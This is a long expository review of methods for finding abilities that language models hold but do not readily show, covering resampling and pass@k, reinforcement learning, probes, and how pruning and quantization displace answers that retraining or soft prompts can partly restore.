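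Choosing is easier when a computer can check the answers, for example by running a program against a set of tests. But the checks are rarely perfect. If 2% of a model's answers are right and 1% of its wrong answers pass the check, about a third of the accepted answers will be wrong, no matter how many samples the user draws. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* concludes that this problem prevents weak coding models from matching the first-attempt accuracy of a strong enough model, whatever the compute budget.

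### What zero successes show

A model that gives no right answer in 100 samples may still be able to produce one. If its true success rate were 3%, it would fail all 100 times with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%, so by the usual 5% standard the tester can rule out only success rates above about 3%. A model with a 1% success rate would have about a 37% chance of failing all 100 times, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

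If a model fails on all n samples, its true success rate could be as high as about 3/n when n is large, which is 0.3% for 1,000 samples. With eight samples the exact limit is 31%, so eight failures are poor evidence that the model lacks an ability.

These limits apply only to the prompt and decoding settings in the test. Many testers use top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest group of most likely tokens that together have, say, 95% of the probability. If the first token of the right answer falls outside that group, the model will never produce that answer, however many samples are drawn. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) advises caution with pass@k because it is very sensitive to decoding settings.

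### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers have used pass@k to ask whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes existing ones easier to see. In the training they study, a model samples answers to problems, an automatic checker marks them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make correct answers more likely.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training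 raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made existing solutions easier to sample but lost some others. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, however, raised a model's scores well above those of its base model.

The base models might have overtaken the others by guessing. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for 25 GSM8K problems that the base model had solved in fewer than 5% of its samples. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning. The check was small and used mostly school-level problems, so it doesn't rule out guessing on harder ones. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer as correct only if another model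 also approved the reasoning, and found that the base model often reached right answers by flawed steps.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with starting models that already wrote out long reasoning. The trained models improved partly by finishing within the token limit more often and partly by being right more often when they finished. Yang also measured "reach", which is the trained model's gain on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the starting model's gain on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. The subtraction is necessary because a model can easily fail eight times by bad luck. When Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, the result held for about five.

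There is also evidence of new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but this did not show in the total score because more problems became unsolvable. Chance could explain part of the result. A model with a true success rate of 0.3% on a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 46% of the time, and would then probably succeed at least once in another 256 attempts without any training. The study's other experiment avoids this difficulty by training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts. Overall pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

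The result also depends on the task and the model's size. In the cross-domain study, the base model with 7 billion weights caught up with its trained version on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, when given enough attempts, but the one with 32 billion never did. On logic puzzles, trained models of both sizes solved more than their base models even when each had many attempts. *KARL* (2026) found a similar gain from training at every number of attempts on agent tasks, where a model acts over several steps.

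*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model cannot solve with any number of samples. Taken literally, this definition would almost rule out expansion, because even UNIFORM, a model that outputs random tokens, would eventually solve every problem. With a realistic limit on samples, most of RL's gains in mathematics seem to come from abilities the base model already had. The case for new abilities is stronger in logic puzzles and agent tasks.

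### Extra tasks and missing cues

Drawing more samples may not help if the test's format is the obstacle. Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for challenges unrelated to the ability a test measures. For example, a test of what babies know about falling objects can hide that knowledge if it also requires motor control. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such demands hurt weaker models more than stronger ones.

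Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion weights, using a demanding format and an easier one for each ability. For grammar, they first asked a model which of two sentences was better, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the easier format, they compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences, as in the example from Millière and Rathkopf. They made a similar comparison for predicting the last word of a passage. For number patterns and trick questions, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose one from a list.

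Models generally did better in the less demanding format, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. This trend was statistically significant for word prediction, number patterns and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the trick questions. The Pythia family of models mostly didn't show it. Hu and Frank also tested one model on number patterns and word prediction at ten points in its training, and both abilities appeared earlier in the easier formats.

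A demanding format can therefore make a small model look further behind a large one than it is. The same may be true of a compressed model and its original, but Hu and Frank did not test compressed models.

In other cases, as with the "What is 2 + 2?" example, a model can do the task but the prompt doesn't make clear what kind of reply is wanted. A base model might continue an exam question with another exam question. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, and the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical replies. When sampled enough times, the models still produced well-formatted, correct solutions to difficult problems.

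A chat model's score also depends on how the prompt is worded. Gekhman and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for Gemma because the one they used for Llama and Mistral did not work well enough. They kept revising their prompts until the models reliably gave the right type of answer, such as a person's name when asked whom someone had married. They acknowledge that a more carefully written prompt might have produced much better scores.

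Training can also supply the missing cue. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short training mainly taught models to use a stable format, while longer training also modestly improved their reasoning. One way to separate these two effects is to give the original model a few examples that show the format but don't help solve the problem.

### When multiple choice overstates ability

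Choosing from a list removes the demands of writing an answer, but it can also give a model credit for an ability it lacks. In one of Hu and Frank's trick questions, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people would say $3. In the choice format, a model passed if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one.

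The smallest models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they gave strange answers a higher probability than either. This means they could pass the choice test on a question they would almost never answer correctly in writing. Larger models gave the tempting answer a much higher probability than the right one, so they could look worse at reasoning even though their mistakes were more sensible.

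Correcting for guessing does not fully solve this problem, because the correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses among all the options. Suppose a model can rule out two of four options because they have the wrong units, and then guesses between the other two. It scores 50%, or 33% after the correction, without being able to work out any of the answers.

Badly chosen multiple-choice options can also make a model look worse. Hu and Frank suggest that deliberately confusing wrong options may explain why models in a study by West and colleagues wrote better answers than they chose. A multiple-choice score therefore depends partly on the wrong options, and testers should compare it with written answers to the same questions.

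### Facts a model encodes but does not write

A model may contain information that its ordinary answers don't reveal. It computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, between reading a question and choosing a token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers, for example, whether a proposed answer is true.

Gekhman and colleagues used probes to look for hidden factual knowledge. They chose questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers because these have many possible answers and are hard to guess. For each question, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the right answer higher. They compared their probe with three scores based on the model's output probabilities. Two measured how likely the model was to write the answer, and the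 third measured how likely it was to call the answer correct when asked.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.012. Pairing each of the two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. Gemma's probability of writing each answer was higher for the right answer in three pairs. Its judgement of whether each answer was correct favoured the right answer in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

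The probe did better than the best of the other scores for all three models and all four types of question. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Llama's figure was low because asking it to judge the answers worked well, so a different question revealed some of the knowledge missing from its written answers.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the sampled answers, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer on 9% of all questions. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%. By the 3/n rule, each sample probably had a less than 0.3% chance of being right on these questions, so repeated sampling was a very poor way to find this knowledge.

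### Does a readable answer count as an ability?

A probe can succeed even if the model lacks the ability, because the probe may compute part of the answer itself. In the salt question, the model's hidden states might contain the concentration, the volume and the molar mass but not their product. A powerful enough probe could learn to multiply the three numbers and output 7.3 grams.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe identifies whether words are nouns, verbs or other parts of speech. The experimenter gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels instead. Because the labels are random, this probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on random labels. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes, which only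 compute a weighted sum of the hidden state, were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on parts of speech.

Experimenters can also design a control for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took hidden states from different points in a model's written reasoning and trained probes to predict which ones, when transplanted, would help the model recover the right answer. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising where a state came from. To rule this out, the experimenters shuffled the labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes did better in all 50 comparisons. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their average advantage was 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

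Control tasks have their own weakness, because they assume that a model's hidden states can't help with a random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. If each word has a fixed random label, for example, hidden states that identify the word make the labels easier to learn. The paper tested a prompt-based probe, which reached 74.5% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels. This made it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test had suggested the opposite.

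In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear probe on one set of facts and tested it on another, so it can't have learned from its training that Volvo made the B58. It might still have used a shortcut, such as ranking real names above invented ones. To help test this, the candidate answers could include one that is correct for a different question. A probe that relies on the shortcut would rank that answer highly too.

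Even if a model's hidden states contain the information, the model may not use it when it writes. Experimenters can test this by changing those states and seeing whether the answers change. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, removing a small set of internal features linked to arithmetic greatly reduced accuracy in mathematics, so the model did rely on them. But strengthening the same features in the base model produced only a small part of the gain from training, so they were not enough on their own.

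Gekhman and colleagues also tried to turn the hidden knowledge into better answers. When the probe chose among each model's 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when the researchers added the right answer to lists that lacked it. The second result shows that a model combined with a probe can recognise more facts than the model states. It doesn't show a hidden ability to state them, because the researchers supplied the answer.

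## Answers a pruned model can select but no longer gives

A pruned model may still pick out an answer that it no longer writes. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen and colleagues measured how often this happens and whether the missing answers were erased or only ranked lower. *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (2023) had drawn a similar distinction between forgotten and displaced knowledge.

### The same questions before and after pruning

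In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on TyDiQA, a set of questions in many languages that come with short passages of text. They used 200 questions in each of nine languages. Each prompt contained the passage, the question and an instruction to answer in a few words. They asked the questions before and after removing half the model's weights with Wanda, which scores each weight by its size and its typical input.

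The study used many languages so that a single pruned model would fail at very different rates. The pruning method, Wanda, measured typical inputs on English text, and accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points in English but by 21.3 in Swahili.

The model answered each question in three formats. In open generation it wrote an answer with greedy decoding, and a program marked the answer correct if it contained the expected words. In candidate-shown generation it also wrote an answer, but the prompt listed the right answer along with three wrong ones. In multiple-choice scoring it wrote nothing, and its answer was whichever of the four options it assigned the highest probability.

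The central measure covers only questions that the intact model got right in both open generation and multiple choice. It is the share of these that the pruned model still selected but no longer wrote. In English this was 12%, and the first row of the table gives it for four other languages. The second row takes all the questions that the pruned model failed under greedy decoding and gives the share for which ten samples included a right answer. (For Arabic and Russian, this share follows from the paper's scores for greedy decoding and for ten samples.)

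| | Swahili | Arabic | Russian | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still selected but no longer written | 39% | 35% | 34% | 50% |
| Failures with a right answer in ten samples | 59% | 33% | 44% | 12% |
| Points lost to pruning, no example in the prompt | 23.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| Points lost to pruning, one example in the prompt | 5.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

Guessing can't explain the first row. A model that had completely lost an answer would pick it from four options a quarter of the time and a wrong one three quarters of the time. If the 39% in Swahili were lucky guesses, three times as many questions, or 117%, would have to fail in both formats, which is impossible. Few questions failed in both.

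However, some of the changes are probably ordinary flips between right and wrong answers. The pruned model stopped writing 12% of these answers in English, but its overall accuracy in English hardly fell, so it must have started getting other questions right. Dutta and colleagues also saw answers change in both directions after adding random noise to a model's weights.

### How far the right answer falls

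The right answer could drop far down the model's ranking and still beat three poor alternatives. Wen and colleagues therefore checked where its first token ranked among all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary. The median rank was 3.5 on questions where the pruned model could select the answer but not write it, compared with 17 on questions that the intact model had already failed.

The comparison matters because the right answer often ranks high even when a model gets the question wrong. A question about a date makes a few dozen tokens far more likely than the rest, so a rank of 3.5 is less impressive than the size of the vocabulary suggests. The intact model's failures show how high the right answer tends to rank when a model fails for reasons other than pruning. If pruning had erased the answers, they should have ranked about as low as they did in those failures, or lower. The control is imperfect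 because the intact model probably failed the harder questions.

The rank of a single token can also be misleading. In the Azores example, the expected answer was "Around 1427", so the token that ranked third was presumably "Around", which contains no information about the year. When the model splits a language's words into many small pieces, the first piece may fit many different answers.

Sampling avoids this problem because it tests whole answers. On 100 questions per language, pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. The fall was also small, at 2.9 points, with beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial answers at each step instead of one.

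Part of this stability comes from the measure. If pruning halves the chance that a sample is right, from 60% to 30%, the chance of at least one right answer in ten samples falls only from 99.99% to 97%. The result shows that the pruned model can still produce the right answers, but pruning may have made them much less likely.

Wen and colleagues then looked only at the questions each model failed under greedy decoding. Ten samples contained a right answer for about 31% of the pruned model's failures, compared with about 20% of the intact model's. The intact model's figure is again the right baseline, because any model will get some of its failures right given ten more attempts.

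The difference between 31% and 20% understates how well sampling recovers the answers that pruning displaced, because both versions of the model failed many of the same questions. The scores on the 900 questions imply about 478 failures before pruning and 560 after. Ten samples contained a right answer for about 91 of the 478 and 167 of the 560, so pruning added about 82 failures and 76 recoveries. These are net figures, since pruning also turned some wrong answers right, but they suggest that sampling can recover most of the displaced answers.

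A user who draws ten samples still has to pick out the right one, which Gekhman and colleagues found hard even with intact models. A stricter test would measure how often the pruned model picks the correct answer from its own samples.

### What one example changes

Adding one worked example to the prompt greatly reduced the gap between the intact and pruned models in most of the languages tested. In Swahili it shrank from 23.5 points to 5.5, but not all of this came from the pruned model improving. The pruned model scored 51.5% with the example, roughly 12 points more than the 39% it had scored without it on half of the same questions. Since the gap shrank by 18 points, the intact model, which scored 57.0% with the example, must have lost about 6.

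The example may also have helped by showing the model which language to answer in, a simpler explanation than a demoted answer. The instruction to answer in a few words was in English even when the passage was not. If the pruned model answered some Russian questions in English, those answers would be marked wrong, but it would still pass multiple choice, and an example with a Russian answer would fix the problem. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the example may have helped by clarifying the expected format or style. Counting the replies in the wrong language would show how much this matters.

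Bengali doesn't fit the pattern of demotion. It had the largest share of answers that the pruned model selected but didn't write, yet sampling recovered only 12% of its failures, the same as in Telugu, and the example closed only a quarter of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that more of the loss may be real in languages whose text the model splits into many pieces. A model can select the right answer in multiple choice even when that answer is far from the top of its ranking.

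### Was the multiple-choice test too easy?

Wen and colleagues ran several checks on the comparison between formats. One problem is that accuracy starts much higher in multiple choice than in open generation, so a drop of ten points means different things in the two formats. They corrected for this by dividing each drop by the accuracy that the format had to lose, which they call headroom normalization. Pruning lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 90.0% to 86.8%. If guessing sets the floor at 25%, the normalized drop is

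(90.0 − 86.8) / (90.0 − 25) ≈ 0.05

which matches the paper's figure. The average normalized drop was 0.21 in open generation and 0.10 when the model wrote its answer after seeing the candidates. Pruning therefore did less damage the more help the format gave.

A list might help only by showing what an answer should look like. To test this, the researchers left the right answer out. Accuracy in written answers was 46.9% with no list, 42.2% with three wrong answers and 32.1% with four unrelated ones, but 75.8% when the list included the right answer. The list therefore helped only when it contained the answer. (The 46.9% equals the intact model's greedy score, so this check may describe the intact model rather than the pruned one.)

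They also replaced the wrong options with ones spelled more like the right answer. With these options, multiple-choice accuracy was 85.0% before pruning and 82.1% after. The overall share of answers that the pruned model selected but no longer wrote barely changed, from 27.2% with the original options to 26.5%.

None of these checks rules out that the model is simply picking the option that appears in the passage. The wrong options were right answers to other questions, so most of them would not appear in the passage for this one. A model could often choose correctly this way without understanding the question, as a keyword search could. Options with similar spelling don't prevent this, because they also came from other questions. A harder test would use other names and dates from the same passage as wrong options.

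The passage also makes open generation easier. A model that copies phrases from it almost at random will sometimes produce the answer within ten attempts, and any reply containing the expected words counts as correct. The comparison with questions the intact model got wrong partly controls for this, since those questions also came with passages.

### Reading and remembering

Because the prompt supplied the passage, the experiment may show that pruned models can still read, without showing whether they remember facts. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) had found a large difference between these two abilities in four pruned models of 13 to 33 billion weights. They pruned each model with SparseGPT and looked for the point at which average accuracy had fallen by 5% of its original value.

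| Task | Weights removed before accuracy fell by 5% |
|---|---|
| Questions with no passage | 30 to 40% |
| Questions with a passage containing the answer | 50 to 60% |
| Questions with a passage containing a made-up answer | 70% |

The last row is a purer test of reading because its answers are made up, so a model could not have remembered them from training. Jaiswal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested Vicuna.

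Wen and colleagues also removed half the weights, which according to Jin and colleagues is enough to damage recall badly while leaving most reading intact. The small loss in English fits this well. The larger losses in other languages show that a pruned model can be given a passage containing the answer, select that answer over three alternatives and still write something else. They don't show that the fact survived in the weights, because the model could have taken it from the passage each time.

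### Quantized models without a passage

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, came closer to testing memory. They gave models the start of a sentence, such as "The capital of [X] is", and checked the next token. Llama-3.1-8B recalled 7,777 facts at full precision. After GPTQ rounded its weights to 4 bits, it got 2,116 (27%) of them wrong. Three other models lost about 12%.

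At 4 bits, the right answer usually stayed near the top of Llama's ranking, often in the first five. At 2 bits, it fell to ranks in the thousands, and the model wrote common tokens such as "the" or a full stop. The model therefore seems to have kept the answer at 4 bits but ranked it too low, and to have lost it at 2 bits.

Zhou and colleagues traced where the answers disappeared using the logit lens, which turns the model's hidden state after each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. For facts that the 4-bit model got wrong, the right answer still gained probability in the middle and later layers before another token overtook it. In the 2-bit model, the right answer's probability stayed near zero in every layer.

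This is better evidence about stored facts than a test with passages, but the rankings covered only four kinds of fact, including citizenship, capitals and professions. A model could do well on some of these with only a rough idea of the answer. For example, if it retained only that a person was from western Europe, the right country might easily be among its first five guesses. Ranks for facts that the full-precision model had already got wrong would provide the control that Wen and colleagues used.

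Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead conclude, in *Through a Compressed Lens*, that quantization typically causes a loss of information and so weakens factual recall, especially in smaller models, although it sometimes improves recall. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can lose some information about a fact and still rank it second or third.

### Why selecting survives longer than writing

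Several studies have found that pruning harms written answers more than multiple choice, though they did not ask the same questions in both formats. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 62.1% to 59.1%, while its score on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without passages, fell from 27.9% to 2.0%. When they removed eight attention layers instead, the model scored 62.0% on MMLU and 20.9% on NQ-Open.

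On GSM8K word problems, which require longer answers, the model without the MLP layers scored zero. A Qwen model pruned the same way produced strings such as "your and your and your" when asked a simple sum. A model in this state can write a proper reply to almost no questions, whatever it still encodes about the answers. This probably explains the score of 2.0%, rather than thousands of separate answers each slipping one place.

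He and colleagues explain the difference between formats by following the errors from the model's scores to its probabilities. If a token had probability pᵢ and pruning changes its score by Δzᵢ, its new probability is

qᵢ = pᵢ e^(Δzᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ e^(Δzⱼ)

at the ordinary sampling setting. If every score rises by the same amount, the probabilities don't change at all. They change when some scores move more than others, and for small changes the distance between the old and new probabilities is about half the variance of Δz, with likely tokens counting most. In multiple choice, only the scores of a few option tokens matter, and the model needs them only once. In writing, the whole vocabulary competes at every step, and each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next. The pruned model's outputs were accordingly much closer to the original's at the first step than later on.

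Turning scores into probabilities can't by itself explain failures under greedy decoding, because it doesn't change which token ranks first. Those failures depend more on the number of competing tokens and the build-up of errors. Suppose the right token scores 10.0, its closest rival in the whole vocabulary scores 9.8, and the best wrong option on the list scores 7.0. If pruning moves every score by up to half a point, the rival can overtake the right answer but the wrong option can't. Moderate damage will therefore usually produce a gap in performance between choosing an answer from a list and generating one, even if the model has no separate ability to recognise answers.

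Other comparisons show gaps of similar size. In *ShortOPD* (2026), two pruned models averaged 51.1% and 69.4% on multiple-choice tests but only 17.2% and 16.2% on written ones. Guessing would score about 31% on those multiple-choice tests, so the gap between the first model's two scores is less meaningful than it looks. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that even after further training, a pruned LLaMA model kept nearly 90% of its original accuracy on classification but only 63.4% on written tasks.

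*Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that small, heavily quantized models can lose the ability to write free-form text while multiple-choice scoring still gives a valid result. "Valid" is a low standard here, because even a completely broken model always gives one option the highest probability and so gets a score.

A model can't pass a programming test by copying the answer from a passage, because a computer runs the code. Ning and colleagues tested compressed models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Pruning sharply reduced success on the first attempt, but the pruned models recovered part of the loss when given 100 attempts. As with the ten samples in Wen and colleagues' test, some of that recovery would occur in any model whose success rate had fallen but not to zero.

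### When the model can't select the answer either

Demotion is the usual result only in some models. Wen and colleagues repeated their test on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In the smaller ones, pruning harmed multiple choice at least as much as open generation after normalization, so the answers were often missing from both. Only the models with 8 and 14 billion weights showed a clear advantage for selecting answers over generating them. Wen and colleagues suggest that larger models may store the same information in several places, but they did not test this.

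Model size alone doesn't explain how often this happens. Phi-3-mini is smaller than the larger Qwen models, yet it could still select but no longer write 49.6% of the answers it had got right in both formats before pruning. The figure was 38.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 28.1% for Qwen3-8B. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because Phi-3-mini and Mistral received their prompts in a chat format and Qwen did not. On XQuAD, a second multilingual set of questions with passages, Qwen3-8B's figure was 31.9%.

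When Wen and colleagues replaced the English calibration text with a balanced set of languages, scores in both multiple choice and open generation improved, but the gap between them stayed close to 44 points. Most of that gap existed before pruning, since the intact model scored 90.0% in multiple choice and about 47% in open generation.

Ning and colleagues found that the pattern seemed to reverse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Pruning reduced multiple-choice scores more than scores for written answers. But the written score measured how closely an answer resembled a reference text, and a false sentence can resemble a true one. Ning and colleagues therefore treat the high written scores as a change in style and the lower multiple-choice scores as a real decline in choosing the truthful answer.

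## Using repair to test what survived compression

Sampling and multiple-choice questions test a compressed model as it is. A tester can also try to repair the model with a little training and see how much of its performance returns. If the model starts answering test questions correctly after training on text that doesn't contain the answers, the information probably survived in the weights. If performance returns only after training on the answers, the model may have relearned them.

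### What the repair must leave out

This kind of test works better for facts than for skills. Suppose pruning leaves a model unable to name the capitals of 100 countries. The tester trains it on 50 of them and asks about the other 50. Learning that Lima is the capital of Peru doesn't help a model work out the capital of Chad, so a gain on the untrained countries suggests that the knowledge survived pruning. But worked solutions to 50 chemistry problems contain the method for the next 50, so a model that improves after training on them may have recovered the method or learned it from the solutions.

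When a model does better on factual questions after repair training, part of the gain can also come from learning the answer format. Including one worked example in the prompt would remove most of this effect before training starts. One such example closed much of the gap between Wen and colleagues' pruned and intact models.

If the training has to include the answers, the speed of relearning still provides some evidence. Psychologists use the term "savings" for the extent to which relearning takes less work than learning the first time:

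savings = 1 − (work to relearn / work to learn the first time)

A network that needed 1,000 training examples to learn a task and 200 to relearn it after damage shows savings of 80%. Nobody knows how much training a large language model first needed to learn a particular fact, so the tester needs a substitute, such as how quickly the compressed model learns false facts of the same kind. Swapping real capitals among neighbouring countries makes a better control than inventing names, because a model with only rough knowledge of the region would learn an invented name more slowly than a real one.

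### Relearning in damaged networks

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) ran a test like the one with the capitals on a small network with 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. The network learned 100 pairs of random ten-digit binary strings, responding to the first string in each pair with the second. Training took 1,300 passes through the list. Hinton and Plaut then damaged what the network had learned by teaching it five new pairs without rehearsing the old ones. They retrained it on some of the old pairs and tracked the average error of its output units separately for the retrained pairs and the other old pairs.

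Retraining 50 pairs improved the other 50 nearly as much in the early passes. The result held even when only ten pairs were retrained and 90 were left out. Because the pairs were random, the retrained ones contained no information about the others. Anything the network got right beyond guessing on the 500 output digits of the 50 left-out pairs therefore had to come from its damaged weights.

Hinton and Plaut compare this to correcting a camera that someone has knocked out of focus. Comparing a blurred photograph of a computer screen with an earlier sharp one shows how to correct the blur, and the same correction sharpens every other picture. In the network, each pair depends on many connections, so retraining on some pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values.

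They also give a geometric explanation, using a network with two inputs and one output, whose two weights define a point on a plane. The points that give the right output for pair A form one straight line, and those for pair B form another. The trained network sits where the lines cross. Damage moves it to a random point on a circle around the crossing, and a little retraining on A then moves it straight towards the line for A.

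The two lines cut the circle into two long arcs and two short ones. Moving towards line A also brings the network closer to line B if it starts on a long arc, but takes it further from B if it starts on a short one. For long random strings of zeros and ones, the equivalent angle between the lines is about 60 degrees. The long arcs then make up two thirds of the circle, so retraining on A helps B about two times out of three.

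This argument works however far the damage moved the weights, but it requires them to be scattered around a solution the network had once reached. Improvement on untrained pairs is therefore evidence of earlier learning, but a lack of improvement is much weaker evidence of loss. If the inputs average zero instead of ranging from 0 to 1, random pairs in a large network barely overlap and the lines are nearly perpendicular. Retraining on one pair then does almost nothing for another, even if the network has retained both equally well.

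*Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) turns the effect into a measurement. A network learns two sets of associations and partly forgets them. The experimenter measures its error on one set, E_pre, retrains it on the other set until performance there is back to its old level, and measures the error on the first set again, E_post. The recovery is

δ = E_pre − E_post

and a positive value means that the network improved on associations it had not practised.

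Compression only partly resembles the damage in these experiments. Rounding errors are rather like random noise. But if pruned weights have to stay at zero, retraining can't restore them, and other weights would have to compensate.

### Repairing a model with a prompt

A repair can also leave the compressed weights unchanged. In *Compress, Then Prompt*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) first tried a written instruction. They used SparseGPT to remove 62.5% of the weights of LLaMA-7B. When asked where Boston is, the pruned model answered that it was a student doing research on Boston. After they added an instruction that began "Please carefully examine the weight matrix within the model, as it may contain errors", it answered "The answer is Boston", and when asked about Omaha, it answered that the city is in the USA.

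Xu and colleagues suggest that the answers improved because the instruction told the model that it was compressed. But a model can't inspect its own weights on request, and any formal instruction might have stopped it from imitating a student asking for help. Comparing the instruction with an unrelated one of the same length would help decide between these explanations. The instruction also made some answers worse. Without it, a 4-bit copy correctly said that Houston is in Texas, but with it, the copy replied that it didn't understand the question.

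They then replaced the instruction with a soft prompt, a set of 100 vectors (lists of numbers) that the model processes before the text as if they were tokens. Training adjusts these vectors, E, to minimise

−Σₜ log P(xₜ | E, x₀, …, xₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability the compressed model gives to each token xₜ of the training text. The compressed weights don't change. For most of the experiments the training text was C4, a large collection of web pages.

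The repair looked complete when measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A copy of LLaMA-7B with half its weights removed and the rest rounded to 4 bits had a perplexity of 17.39 on a collection of newspaper text, compared with 11.02 for the intact model. Adding the soft prompt lowered the compressed model's perplexity to 10.64, but the intact model was tested without a prompt.

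In another of their experiments, with prompts trained on the newspaper collection itself, the 3-bit model's perplexity improved from 15.74 to 7.76, but the intact model's also improved, from 11.02 to 6.86. Much of the gain therefore had nothing to do with compression. The gap between the models shrank from 4.72 without prompts to 0.90 with them. Perplexity exaggerates this change because it grows exponentially with the model's average loss. Measured by loss, the gap shrank by about 65%, so the prompt still seems to have made up for some of the damage.

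Xu and colleagues also tested whether prompts trained on web text helped compressed models answer questions. The table shows accuracy on HellaSwag and PIQA, two multiple-choice tests of common sense. The intact model scored 49.7% on HellaSwag and 70.2% on PIQA. "Share regained" is the gain from the prompt divided by the loss from compression.

| Compressed copy of LLaMA-7B | HellaSwag, without and with prompt (%) | Share regained | PIQA, without and with prompt (%) | Share regained |
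|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of weights removed | 44.9 → 46.9 | 42% | 68.2 → 68.9 | 35% |
| 62.5% removed | 38.0 → 43.3 | 45% | 63.8 → 66.8 | 47% |
| 75% removed | 28.0 → 34.4 | 29% | 54.9 → 61.4 | 42% |
| 3-bit weights | 44.6 → 45.9 | 25% | 67.4 → 68.8 | 50% |
| 2-bit weights | 24.0 → 29.4 | 21% | 49.1 → 56.3 | 34% |

The prompts restored between a fifth and a half of the lost accuracy. The table has no scores for the intact model with a trained prompt, so these shares may be too high. A trained prompt improved the intact model's perplexity, and if it also improved accuracy, part of each gain is not recovery from compression.

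The 2-bit model scored no better than guessing on either test before the repair and somewhat better afterwards. Its perplexity on newspaper text fell from 5,883 to 30, but the model regained only a fifth of its lost HellaSwag accuracy. So perplexity can improve greatly while most of an ability is still missing. The model may also have learned something about plausible sentences from the web text, which would help on HellaSwag even if no earlier ability had survived compression.

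The results were unclear on two tests that depend more on school knowledge. The 3-bit model rose from 37.8% to 40.4% on elementary science questions, but the standard error of each score was 2.2 points. It scored 35.8% both times on a European history exam.

Prompts trained on one compressed copy often helped another. A prompt trained on a 4-bit model lowered the perplexity of a copy with half its weights pruned. Rounding and pruning damage a model in different ways, so a prompt that helps with both probably does something more general than undo one kind of damage.

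### Was the knowledge forgotten or displaced?

*Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* used repairs to test whether compression erases knowledge or only displaces it. The paper calls knowledge forgotten if the model can recover it only from an outside source, and displaced if it is still in the weights but the model's usual way of reaching it no longer works.

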